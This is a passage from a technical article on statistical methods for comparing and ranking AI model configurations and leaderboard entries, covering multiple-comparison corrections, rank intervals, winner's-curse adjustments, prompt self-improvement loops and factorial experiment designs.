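In his example, four versions of a decision-tree program ran on 14 datasets. The Friedman test found a difference among them, but the Nemenyi test found no significant difference between any two, because the best and worst average ranks were 1.18 apart and the test required 1.25. If the researchers had planned to compare only the three tuned versions with the original, Holm's procedure would have found two of them better.

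The sample size here is the number of datasets, regardless of how many items each contains. If 48 configurations were compared on 14 datasets, the critical difference in average rank would be about 21 places out of 48.

A more basic flaw of the Nemenyi test is that its result for A and B depends on which other configurations are in the study. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives an example in which A beats B by 30 points on ten datasets and loses by 30 points on ten others. A direct comparison finds no difference between them. When three more algorithms are added to the study, the average ranks of A and B become 2 and 3.5. This gap of 1.5 exceeds the required 1.4, so the test finds a significant difference between A and B.

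The same thing happened with real classifiers on 54 datasets, where the difference between two versions of naive Bayes was significant in seven of the ten possible groups of four classifiers that included both. A developer could exploit this by adding several weaker variants of a new method to the comparison. On datasets where the new method beats its rival, the variants also push the rival down the ranking, but where the rival wins, the variants rank below both. A grid with several methods per model has many such groups of related configurations, even if nobody intends to exploit them.

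The flaw can also hide real differences. In another of their examples, a direct test detected a real difference 94% of the time, but the Nemenyi test detected it less than 5% of the time because three much better algorithms had raised the threshold. Benavoli and colleagues recommend tests that use only the two algorithms being compared, with a correction such as Bonferroni or Holm. For a grid on one dataset, McNemar's test meets that requirement.

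### Finding the configurations that could be best

Someone choosing a configuration needs to know which ones could be the best, not whether the 30th differs from the 40th. *Comparison with the best*, which the statistician Jason Hsu developed in the 1980s, tests only whether each configuration could be the best. In the running example, it would rule out any configuration more than about 4.7 points behind the top score, whereas comparing all pairs requires a gap of 6.6 points. The truly best configuration has at least a 95% chance of not being ruled out.

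The *model confidence set*, which Peter Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason introduced in 2011, has a similar aim. It tests whether all the configurations could be equally good. If it finds a difference, it removes the worst configuration and tests the rest, repeating until it finds no difference. In the running example, the first removal requires a gap of about 6.6 points between the top and bottom scores.

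If several configurations tie for first place, the model confidence set is designed to keep all of them with 95% probability, while comparison with the best is designed only to keep each one individually with that probability. When all 48 are equal, comparison with the best would usually drop at least one.

A developer can reasonably choose the cheapest configuration from such a set, but being in the set doesn't show that a configuration is as good as the winner.

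### Rank intervals

A *rank interval* is the range of ranks a configuration could plausibly hold. Its best possible rank is one more than the number of configurations that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of configurations minus the number that are significantly worse. For example, if 3 of 48 configurations are significantly better than a given one and 20 are significantly worse, its interval runs from 4th to 28th place.

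*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds such intervals from paired tests, applying Holm's procedure separately to each configuration's comparisons. The interval for any configuration chosen in advance then contains its true rank at least 95% of the time. The guarantee doesn't cover a configuration chosen for its high rank, such as the winner.

For confidence intervals to cover all the ranks at once, researchers must correct for comparing every pair. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) does this with Holm's procedure or a bootstrap. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) uses Tukey's test, which is based on the largest difference expected among normally distributed scores.

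Such intervals can be very wide. Suppose the true scores in the running example have a standard deviation of 5 points. The top configuration's interval would then run from 1st to about 8th, but a mid-ranked configuration's would run from about 6th to 43rd. The intervals are wide because there must almost never be an error in any pair, which is a much stricter requirement than getting most pairs right.

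Neuhof and Benjamini applied their method to 15 language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The intervals separated several groups of models in high school macroeconomics, but in abstract algebra they overlapped almost completely, so the ranking showed no detectable difference between any of the models.

A simpler method, which resamples the data and takes the resulting range of ranks, fails when configurations are tied. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, its 95% intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for their own method. Resampling starts from the observed scores, so it treats a lucky lead as partly real. It will therefore make the ranking look too certain in a large grid with many nearly equal configurations.

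### Leaderboards that people keep checking

Public leaderboards also produce false differences because people check them repeatedly. If a researcher tests two equally good configurations after every new batch of runs and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% with one test to about 14% with five and 25% with 20. Correcting for the number of pairs compared doesn't account for these repeated tests.

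In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that stays valid however often people check the results. For each claim that A beats B, it keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and rises or falls with each new run. If A is no better than B, the expected score never exceeds 1, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. When many pairs are compared, the method uses a version of Holm's procedure to require more evidence.

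One study ran ten open models 20 times each on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In 9 of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the ranking based on all 20, always among the same three closely matched models. The study's method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two runs, while the three closely matched models remained unresolved even after 20.

Users can also require a minimum lead. The method confirmed Granite-4.1-8B's 0.7-point lead over Phi-4 as a real difference, but no longer did when the researchers required a lead of more than 1 point.

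These guarantees apply only to the fixed-benchmark question, and they require independent runs. If several runs reuse the same saved answers or are affected by the same server problem, the evidence scores can be too high, and readers can't detect this from the table of results.

### Whether to correct at all

Some researchers think that correcting for multiple comparisons is a mistake. Rothman (1990), in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons*, argues that reducing false positives this way means missing more real effects. He also objects to what he sees as the underlying assumption, that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe. In his view, this assumption undermines empirical science, which takes for granted that nature follows regular laws.

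Frane points out that corrections for multiple comparisons don't assume that all the configurations are equal, which Rothman is right to consider a strange starting assumption for a real grid. Even if only two of the tested differences are truly zero, the family-wise error rate without correction can be almost twice the intended 5%. Bonferroni and similar methods also allow a conclusion about each difference, not only about whether all of them are zero.

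Frane recommends that researchers make up for the loss of power by collecting more data instead of accepting more false positives. That is sound advice for someone planning a study, but it helps the reader of a finished grid less, because they can't add items and may miss real differences.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, raise a different objection. They rarely believe that two effects are exactly equal, so they care less about false positives than about getting the direction or size of a difference wrong. They fit a *multilevel model* instead of raising the threshold. The model treats the true values as coming from a common distribution and pulls the estimates towards each other. This *shrinkage* is stronger when the true values seem to lie close together.

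If τ is again the standard deviation of the true scores and σ the standard error of each configuration's own error (1.17 points in the running example), shrinkage multiplies the ratio of a gap to its standard error by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}}.$$

For the 95% interval of a difference to exclude zero, the observed gap must then reach the following size:

| Standard deviation of the true scores | Gap needed after shrinkage |
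|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8.2 points |
| 1 point | 5.0 points |
| 2 points | 3.7 points |
| 5 points | 3.3 points |

The Bonferroni threshold for all pairs is 6.7 points in every row. Shrinkage is stricter than Bonferroni when the configurations are nearly equal, and almost as lenient as a single test when they differ widely.

Gelman and colleagues tested a multilevel model in a simulation based on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where true effects were small compared with the noise. Without correction, 7% of the comparisons between schools were significant, but only 63% of those had the right direction, compared with 50% expected from guessing. With the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right direction. The share of simulated studies with at least one significant comparison fell from 47% to 5%.

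The case for shrinkage is strong in a large grid, because 48 scores give a reasonable estimate of how widely the true scores vary. With five configurations, the estimate would be poor. The statistical model also has to fit the grid. If the configurations form two distant groups, a single bell curve will overestimate the variation within each group, so near-ties within a group will get almost no correction. A statistical model with a separate curve for each group would avoid this.

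The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. In a blog discussion of an early version of the paper, Gelman (2008) wrote that researchers who don't use such pooling do need to worry about multiple comparisons. The published paper also says a Bonferroni correction "may not be such a bad idea" for a claim that attractive parents have more daughters, where true differences are tiny and the data allowed about 20 comparisons. Most grids report unpooled scores, so by this reasoning they need a correction too.

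Demšar later moved away from the tests he had recommended. He co-wrote *Time for a Change* (Benavoli et al., 2017), which calls on machine learning researchers to replace significance tests with Bayesian methods.

### Errors that remain after correction

Every correction relies on the standard error, so if the standard error leaves out a source of variation, the corrected results will still contain too many false positives. In the earlier example, where retraining shifts true scores by a standard deviation of 1 point, comparing training methods requires a standard error of 2.2 points, but a team with one trained model per cell would use 1.65. With Bonferroni for all 1,128 pairs, the team would make an average of about 2.2 false claims per study instead of 0.05, and about half of such studies would contain at least one. Server problems that shift whole runs by the same amount would cause just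 as many false claims. Shrinkage doesn't solve this, because it would treat the extra variation as real differences between the methods.

Observed gaps that pass a correction are still larger on average than the true differences, because only large gaps pass. Stricter thresholds make this worse. Suppose two configurations truly differ by 2 points. The observed gap averages 4.2 points when it is significant as a single planned comparison, 6.0 when it passes the correction for 47 comparisons, and 7.2 when it passes the correction for all pairs. A team that applies the strictest correction may therefore be right about which configuration is better but report more than three times the true difference.

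## Estimating what the winner would score on new items

The winner's score is too high because the researchers used the same items to choose the configuration and to measure it. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner on one set of items and report its score on another.

Suppose the team in the running example ranks its 48 configurations on 250 of the 500 items. Luck affects scores more when there are fewer items, so the top score on this half averages 3.7 points too high. That luck doesn't carry over to the other 250 items, so the winner's score there averages 64%, its true score.

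Splitting the items makes the estimate of the winner's score less precise. A score on 250 items has a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 2.1 on all 500. The choice of winner also gets slightly worse. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the regret from choosing on half the items is about 1.0 points instead of 0.6.

Splitting removes the bias, but it doesn't always make the reported score more accurate. If all the configurations have the same true score, the root mean squared error, which includes both bias and chance, is 3.2 points for the inflated score on 500 items and 3.0 for the unbiased score on 250. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the inflated score is more accurate, with an error of 2.5 points against 3.0. The case for splitting is that its errors go in both directions, so they cancel when someone compares or averages many results,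 while inflation does not.

A team that can get 500 new items of the same kind can avoid this loss. It can rank the grid on all the old items and then run the winner on the new ones, which adds 500 answers to the 24,000 it already has. It should also run a baseline on the new items, because they may be harder than the old ones, as happened when Recht's team rebuilt ImageNet. Comparing the winner with the baseline is then a single test that needs no correction for the other 46 configurations.

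### Correcting the score from the existing answers

Often there are no new items and the dataset is too small to split. If the researchers have each configuration's result on each item, they can estimate the inflation and subtract it. Xu and colleagues do this with an *m-out-of-N bootstrap*, which imitates the selection on smaller datasets drawn from the real one. For the running example, it would work like this:

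1. Draw 268 of the 500 items at random with replacement, keeping all 48 configurations' answers to an item together. (The default size is N to the power 0.9, rounded down.)
2. Rank the configurations again on these 268 items.
3. Take the new winner's score on the 268 items and subtract the same configuration's score on all 500.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 items are noisier than scores on 500.

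The result is the estimated inflation of the top score. The same procedure gives an adjustment for second place, third place and so on. Each adjustment applies to a rank, not to a particular configuration.

The ordinary bootstrap, which would draw 500 items each time, fails here for the same reason it fails for rank intervals. When configurations are truly tied, it treats leads that arose by chance as real differences. With smaller resamples, the added noise is larger than these leads, so the tied configurations have more equal chances of ranking first.

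For normal errors and equally good configurations, the estimated inflation averages 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true inflation, where m is the number of items in the resample and N is the number in the dataset. The ordinary bootstrap uses m = N, so its estimate averages 71% of the true inflation, however many items the dataset contains. Resampling 268 of 500 items raises this to 81%, and much smaller resamples would bring it close to 100%. But small resamples also obscure real differences between configurations, which makes the correction subtract too much. The table shows the average estimates for the running example.

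| Standard deviation of the true scores | Actual inflation | Estimate with 268 items | Estimate with 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all equal) | 2.6 points | 2.1 points | 1.8 points |
| 1 point | 2.0 points | 1.9 points | 1.6 points |
| 2 points | 1.3 points | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 points | 0.6 points | 0.8 points | 0.6 points |

### An audit of public leaderboards

Xu's team applied the method to a February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries scored on the same 500 software issues. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus but with different scaffolds, tied for first place at 79.2%. The method lowered both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. A single winner's score would have dropped by 1.1 points, but the two leaders each got the average of the adjustments for first and second place.

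The same resamples show how secure each rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third entry in 26.4%. An entry's rank interval is the middle 80% of the ranks it held across the resamples. For both leaders, this interval ran from 1st to 6th. The researchers go down the leaderboard and put entries in the same *tier* as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. The top tier contained 13 entries, or 29 when the intervals covered 99% of the ranks. These intervals describe how the ranks vary between resamples and don't have the guaranteed coverage of Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals.

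In 2025, the record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Such small gains warrant caution, but comparing them with 0.9 points is only a rough check. The earlier record was also inflated, so part of the inflation cancels out in the difference between the two records.

Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. On 12 of them, the top tier held more than one entry. Some of the results:

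| Benchmark | Items | Entries | Top score | Adjusted | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |

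A small dataset required a larger adjustment than a long list of entries did. Tau2 Airline, a customer-service benchmark, has only seven entries, but its adjustment was more than three times that of SWE-bench Verified, which has 173.

### How well the correction works

To test the method, the researchers randomly split each benchmark's items in half, ranked the entries on one half and checked the winner's score on the other, repeating this 200 times per benchmark. The winner's average error was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Inflation is about 1.4 times as large on half a dataset as on the whole. On LiveBench instruction following, the correction removed only 4.6 of the 7.8 points of inflation, while on Tau2 Airline it removed 1.6 points too many.

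They also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, and compared four corrections. One splits the dataset in half, measures how much the winner's score drops from one half to the other, averages this drop over 200 splits, scales it down to suit the full dataset and subtracts it from the winner's score. Another, shrinkage, pulls scores towards the average.

| Correction | Remaining inflation | Typical error |
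|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 points | 1.97 points |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 points | 1.55 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 points | 1.62 points |
| Shrinkage | 1.10 points | 1.75 points |
| Repeated splitting | 0.06 points | 1.64 points |

Repeated splitting removed inflation best, and the m-out-of-N bootstrap had the smallest typical error. But even the best correction reduced the typical error by only about a fifth. Most of the remaining error is ordinary noise, such as from a set of items that happens to be easy for every entry. Reanalyzing the same answers can't remove this noise, so a corrected score still needs an error bar.

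The mathematical guarantee assumes a fixed set of entries, items drawn independently from one large pool, and entries that fall into groups, with exactly equal true scores within each group and clear gaps between groups. Xu's team calls the last assumption an idealization. In one of their examples, two models differed by 10 points, so the winner's score was barely inflated, but the method still subtracted about 0.2 points.

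Independence is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified because its 500 issues come from only 12 code repositories. When the researchers let all the issues from a repository vary together, the adjustment for first place hardly changed (1.16 points instead of 1.12), but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. On Tau2 Telecom, which has three kinds of issue, the same change raised the adjustment from 0.18 to 1.05 points. That figure is very rough because there are only three groups, but it suggests that the small adjustment in the table above may not be large enough.

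The adjustment also depends on the size of the resamples, which is set by an exponent. The researchers fixed the exponent at 0.9 before they saw the results. Of the exponents from 0.4 to 0.9, it gave the smallest adjustment on every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, the adjustment was 0.9 points, but would have been 1.9 with an exponent of 0.4. The researchers consider the results stable, but the 0.9 points are better read as a cautious estimate than a precise one.

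Resampling the items also captures random variation from decoding, as long as it is independent across items, because each recorded answer already includes that variation. Resampling can't detect shocks that affected a whole run, or whether developers tuned their systems to the benchmark.

### Conditional inference on the winner

Economists have the same problem when they pick the best job-training program from a set of noisy estimates. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops estimates and confidence intervals that account for the selection. Its *conditional* method finds which true scores would make the winning configuration's observed result plausible, given that it won.

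Suppose each configuration had answered a separate set of 500 items, so that the errors are independent and each score has a standard error of 2.1 points. The winner had to beat the runner-up, so its score of 68% comes from a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score. The *median-unbiased estimate* is the true score at which a winner would score above 68% half the time. The confidence interval contains the true scores for which 68% is neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low.

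| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Median-unbiased estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 67.9% | 62.9% to 72.1% |
| 2 points | 67.3% | 59.4% to 72.0% |
| 0.5 points | 62.3% | 35.3% to 71.2% |

The ordinary interval would be 63.9% to 72.1% in every row. The correction hardly changes it when the winner has a clear lead, but when the lead is narrow, the corrected interval extends so low that it is almost useless. Even a very weak configuration would win narrowly on the rare occasions when it won, so a narrow win can't rule out a very low true score.

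*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) puts this in terms of tests. Suppose a team tests whether each configuration's true score exceeds 60%. At the 5% level, the conditional test accepts the claim for the winner only if the winner's p-value is less than a twentieth of the next smallest. If the runner-up has a p-value of 0.01, the winner needs one below 0.0005. In a grid of 48 configurations with several near-ties at the top, this will rarely happen.

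*Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that the conditional intervals can even become infinitely long, and explains the *hybrid* method that Andrews and his co-authors use to avoid this. The method starts from an interval wide enough to hold for all the configurations at once, about 6.9 points to either side in the example, and uses it to limit how far the conditional interval can extend. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out that this gives a weaker guarantee. The hybrid interval is right 95% of the time on average over whichever configurations might have won, but not necessarily for each particular winner.

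The guarantee a team needs depends on its claim. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) gives the example of a clinical trial. A claim about drug A, made because drug A won, needs the conditional guarantee. For a claim about the winning treatment, whichever it is, the average guarantee may be enough. Similarly, a developer about to deploy one particular configuration needs the conditional guarantee, while the average guarantee may be enough for someone who tracks a leaderboard's top score over time.

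Both methods assume that the errors are roughly normal and that researchers can estimate how those errors are related. They also require an exact description of how the winner was chosen. For example, picking the highest score among the configurations the team found affordable requires a different calculation from picking the highest score overall.

Readers of a grid often care about the runners-up as well. The method in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) is most precise for the winner but also gives informative intervals for configurations close behind. The lowest scores tend to be too low, and *Inference for Losers* (Andrews, Bowen and colleagues, 2022) provides corrections for them.

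### Shrinking the winner's score

*Empirical Bayes* methods shrink scores much as a multilevel model does, using a spread of the true scores that they estimate from the grid itself:

$$\text{corrected score} = \text{average} + \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,(\text{score} - \text{average}),$$

where τ is again the standard deviation of the true scores and σ is the standard error of each configuration's own error, 1.17 points in the running example. If τ is 2 points, the observed scores have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points and the winner leads the average by about 5.2. The formula keeps 75% of that lead and removes 1.3 points, exactly the expected inflation. If all the configurations are equal, the observed spread is no larger than the noise, τ comes out near zero, and the winner's score shrinks to the average.

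A team that overlooked the shared items would set σ to the standard error of a single score, 2.1 points, and conclude that nearly all the observed spread was noise. It would then keep about 14% of the winner's lead instead of 75%. The team can avoid this mistake by using the item-level table to calculate σ from the variance of the paired differences.

Shrinkage also needs a suitable distribution for the true scores, which is probably why it removed only 0.3 points in the simulated leaderboards. The 173 entries ranged from very weak to very strong, so the leader's score appeared to contain almost no luck, even though its real competition was a few close rivals. The method suits a grid of similar configurations better than a public leaderboard.

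*Overcoming the winner's curse* (2024) makes the same point about features that companies launch after randomized tests. The Bayesian estimates don't overstate the features' effect if the assumed distribution of true effects is correct.

### When earlier results decide what to try next

The corrections so far assume that the researchers fixed all the configurations in advance. But people who develop prompts usually look at the scores, change the prompt and test again on the same items. Subtracting the inflation for a grid of 48 doesn't account for the candidates they tried because of an earlier lucky result.

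A clean solution is to end the search, freeze the candidates and evaluate them on items that were not used in the search. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* builds on this with a method called SIREN, which takes the shortlist from a search and randomly splits a separate pool of items in half ten times. For each split, SIREN uses one half to set a weight for each candidate and the other half to measure the candidates' scores. It takes the weighted average of these scores, then averages the results over the splits. The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap that randomly reweights the items and accounts for each item's effect on both the weights and the scores.

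The weights make better candidates count more without choosing a single winner. A candidate with score s gets a weight proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where the experiments fix T at 1. When candidates are nearly tied, a small change in the data can change the winner, which makes confidence intervals based on a single winner less reliable. In a simulation, 95% intervals of this kind contained the right value only 89.8% of the time in the worst case, compared with at least 93.7% for the weighted version.

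This choice also changes what SIREN estimates. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with T = 1 a candidate that scores 34% gets only 4% more weight than one that scores 30%. The estimate is therefore close to the unweighted average score of the shortlist, which can be well below the score of the candidate the team would deploy.

In one set of the paper's mathematics experiments, random search produced the prompts for 11 open models with four search budgets each. The reference value was the weighted average that SIREN is designed to estimate. SIREN matched it almost exactly, and the highest score was 3.1 points above it on average. When the team compared each method with its own target on fresh data, over 176 cases in mathematics and law, the average error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Most of the 3.1 points therefore came from the difference between the two targets,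 not from inflation of the highest score. SIREN is useful for judging how good a search procedure's shortlists are, but someone who will deploy the top candidate needs that candidate's own score on untouched items.

### Loops in which a model improves its own instructions

In a self-improvement loop, a language model rewrites its own instructions, tests the new versions and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. This is adaptive search without a person involved, and it can run for many rounds on the same few items.

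Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far the scores inside such a loop differ from scores on new items. In each round, a Qwen model saw some of its failures and wrote four new versions of its instructions. The loop scored them on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which it reused in every round. Hu and Tang separately scored the final instructions on 600 held-out items. They preregistered the main study and ran it eight times in each of four settings. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), recognizing what bank customers want (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K).

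With 16 selection items, the final score in the loop was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the held-out items. With 256 selection items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. On Banking77 with 16 items, the score in the loop rose by an average of 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

More selection items also led to better instructions on TREC. With 256 items instead of 16, the held-out gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller of two Qwen models and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger. On GSM8K, the number of items made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

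The discrepancy persisted in follow-up experiments where Hu and Tang started from instructions that were already good, which left little to improve. They tested a loop with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, and GEPA, a published program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on its failures. The table compares the gains on the selection items and the held-out items, in points.

| Method and task | 16 items: selection gain | 16 items: held-out gain | 256 items: selection gain | 256 items: held-out gain |
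|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| GEPA, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Each figure averages only four or five runs, so the small held-out gains are uncertain, but the gap between selection and held-out gains with 16 items is large enough to be clear even with so few runs.

A configuration with an inflated score can still be a good one. When GEPA started from a simple prompt, its held-out gains were about the same with 16 items as with 256. Scores from the smaller set were unreliable, but testing each prompt on fewer items meant GEPA could try ten times as many prompts within the same budget.

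### Stricter rules for accepting a change

If the selection score is so unreliable, it seems sensible to demand more than a slightly higher score before accepting a new version. The formula behind shrinkage gives the threshold. Suppose the true effects of proposed changes average μ, with a standard deviation of s, and a measured gain has a standard error of e. If the errors are independent, a change is worth accepting when its measured gain exceeds

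$$-\mu\,\frac{e^2}{s^2}.$$

In Hu and Tang's first experiments, most changes after the first round did harm, so μ was negative and the threshold positive. For example, if μ is −5 points, s is 3 points, and a measured gain has a variance of 0.1 per item, a new version tested on 256 items would have to score about 2 points higher to be accepted. With 16 items it would have to score about 35 points higher, so a loop with 16 items should reject nearly every new version.

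In complete runs, stricter rules didn't help. With 16 items, a rule based on this formula scored 2.1 points lower on held-out items than accepting any higher score. Choosing on half the items and confirming on the other half scored 1.6 points lower. Neither difference was statistically clear. Requiring a significant McNemar test clearly hurt performance on TREC, lowering the score by 7.4 points with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger.

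One possible reason is that reusing the items already makes it hard for the loop to accept a new version. The current version was selected partly through luck on these items, so a new version has to beat an inflated score. This protects the loop against harmful changes, but it may also block good ones. Hu and Tang's data fit this explanation but don't establish it.

A small audit set did help. The researchers scored the starting instructions and the current ones on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop had used. The audit removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many real gains, and Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred items.

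### Testing an update to the winner

An inflated score can be useful when it is the baseline for a later comparison. Suppose a team picks the best of several models on 256 items, trains it further and wants to know whether the update improved it. The gain is the new score minus the old one, so inflation in the old score makes the gain look smaller. Reusing the old items therefore makes the team less likely to adopt a useless update, although the usual advice is to avoid the inflation by testing both versions on new items.

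Chen and Li (2026) turned this into a guarantee in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*. If the update is no better than the selected model, a one-sided McNemar test on the reused items accepts it at most 5% of the time, however closely the candidates' answers are related. Reuse also saves money because the team already has the old model's answers, so each reused item takes one new evaluation instead of two. With 256 evaluations, the team can compare the two versions on 256 old items or 128 new ones.

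The disadvantage is that real improvements also look smaller. In Chen and Li's experiments with fine-tuned Qwen and Mistral models, the measured gain was 1.1 to 1.8 points too low on average. Whether the extra items make up for this depends on the size of the improvement. In a reanalysis of 112 earlier updates that had all improved accuracy, a test that combined reused and new items accepted 88% of them, compared with 77% for a test on new items alone. In two new studies, where the good updates improved accuracy by 10 to 12 points, the two approaches led to about equally accurate models because both detected most of the gains.

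The guarantee covers a single update, and the team must decide how to train it before seeing the results on the selection items. If the team trains the model on the questions that the winner got wrong, the update may do better on those items than on new ones, and the team would then need new items to test it fairly.

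## What a single-run grid shows when results are averaged over models

In the running example, every method is run with all eight models, so a team can average a method's gain over the baseline across eight pairs of runs. Statisticians call this *hidden replication* because each method is run eight times, even though each cell is run only once.

A grid like this is a *factorial experiment*, which combines every setting of one factor with every setting of another. The statistician Ronald Fisher promoted such designs for farm trials in 1926, against the common advice to study one question at a time. *Complex Experiments* (Yates, 1935) describes a hypothetical case in which one researcher tests fertilizers on a single crop variety while another tests varieties with a single fertilizer. If the second researcher finds a better variety, nobody knows whether the fertilizer results apply to it. A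 combined experiment avoids this problem, and each plot is also "used twice over", once to compare fertilizers and once to compare varieties.

In the running example, the grid tests six methods on eight models in 48 runs. A team could instead test the six methods on one model and the eight models with one method. It would then need 90 runs to average over as many runs for each method and each model as the grid does, and its conclusions about methods would still rest on a single model.

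### Row effects, column effects and the remainder

The table below gives invented results for three models, each run with a baseline and two methods. Each cell shows the score in percent, with the *remainder* in brackets.

| Model | Baseline | Method X | Method Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61 (0) | 63 (−1) | 65 (+1) | 63 |
| B | 63 (+1) | 65 (0) | 64 (−1) | 64 |
| C | 62 (−1) | 67 (+1) | 66 (0) | 65 |
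| Average | 62 | 65 | 65 | 64 |

Model C and method X each average 1 point above the overall average of 64. If the two effects added up, C with X would score 66. It scored 67, so the remainder is 1 point.

Both methods gain 3 points on average, but X gains 5 points on C and only 2 on A. This could be an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of a method depends on the model. In Yates's example, a trial with peas, nitrogen raised the total yield by 47.8 units without potash and by 19.6 with it. The average of the two, 33.7, is the *main effect* of nitrogen. Yates had six plots of each combination, so he could compare the interaction with the variation between identical plots.

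A table with one score per cell doesn't allow this comparison, because its remainder contains both interaction and noise. *DEPART* (2026), which analyses results from 7 models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, leaves out the three-way interaction for this reason. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) warns against describing the remainder from a main-effects analysis as pure repeat noise.

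Results for each item partly solve this problem. A team can calculate how much more X helped C than A on each item, then use the spread of these values to get a standard error. In the running example, the standard error would be 2.3 points, so a difference of 3 points could easily be due to chance. This tests whether the interaction would hold on new items. To judge whether X suits C better on these exact 500 items, the team would need to know the run-to-run noise, which it can't isolate without repeated runs. A server problem that affected only one cell would also look like an interaction.

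### Averaging a gain over eight models

For one model in the running example, the gain from a method has a standard error of 1.65 points. Averaging over eight models divides the run-to-run part of that error by √8, because the runs vary independently. The part that comes from the choice of test items may not shrink as much. For instance, if a method gives the model a calculator, it will help all eight models on the same arithmetic items, so a dataset with unusually many such items will overstate the gain on every model.

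The table shows both extremes. In the last row, each method suits the same items for every model, so the assumption that all pairs of configurations are equally correlated is relaxed there.

| Gain measured on | Run-to-run noise | Item-sampling noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.41 points | 0.85 points | 1.65 points |
| Eight models, different items suit the method in each | 0.50 points | 0.30 points | 0.58 points |
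| Eight models, the same items suit the method in all | 0.50 points | 0.85 points | 0.98 points |

If a method's true gain is 2 points, a test on one model would detect it in 23% of studies. Averaging over eight models raises this to 93% in the better case and 53% in the worse one. The grid is therefore much better for testing whether a method helps these models on average than for identifying the best cell.

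A team can get the right standard error by averaging the eight gains on each item and calculating it from the variation among those 500 averages. Treating the 8 × 500 results as 4,000 independent observations would give a standard error of 0.58 points when the correct figure is 0.98.

### When a method wins on every model

The *sign test* uses only the direction of each gain. If a method made no difference, each of the eight models would be equally likely to score higher or lower with it, apart from ties. The probability that all eight scores would change in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁸, so the two-sided p-value is 0.0078. This is below the 0.01 threshold set by a Bonferroni correction for comparing five methods with the baseline.

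If the method wins on seven models and loses on one, the test's p-value rises to 0.07, so a single loss is enough to make the result non-significant. With only six models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.031, which is not significant after correcting for five methods, however large the gains are.

The sign test also assumes that the gains are independent, which may not hold when the models are tested on the same items. If the same items suit the method in every model, as in the last row of the table, a method with no advantage on new items would still change all eight models' scores in the same direction in about 9% of studies, instead of 0.8%. Eight wins out of eight are then good evidence that the method helps on this benchmark, but weaker evidence that it helps on other items.

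### Tests for experiments without repeats

Statisticians have long had to analyse experiments with one observation per cell, often with no item-level data. Their tests rely on an assumption about what real effects look like instead of repeated observations.

John Tukey's *one-degree-of-freedom test*, from 1949, looks for an interaction of one particular shape:

$$\text{remainder} = \lambda \times \text{row effect} \times \text{column effect} + \text{noise}$$

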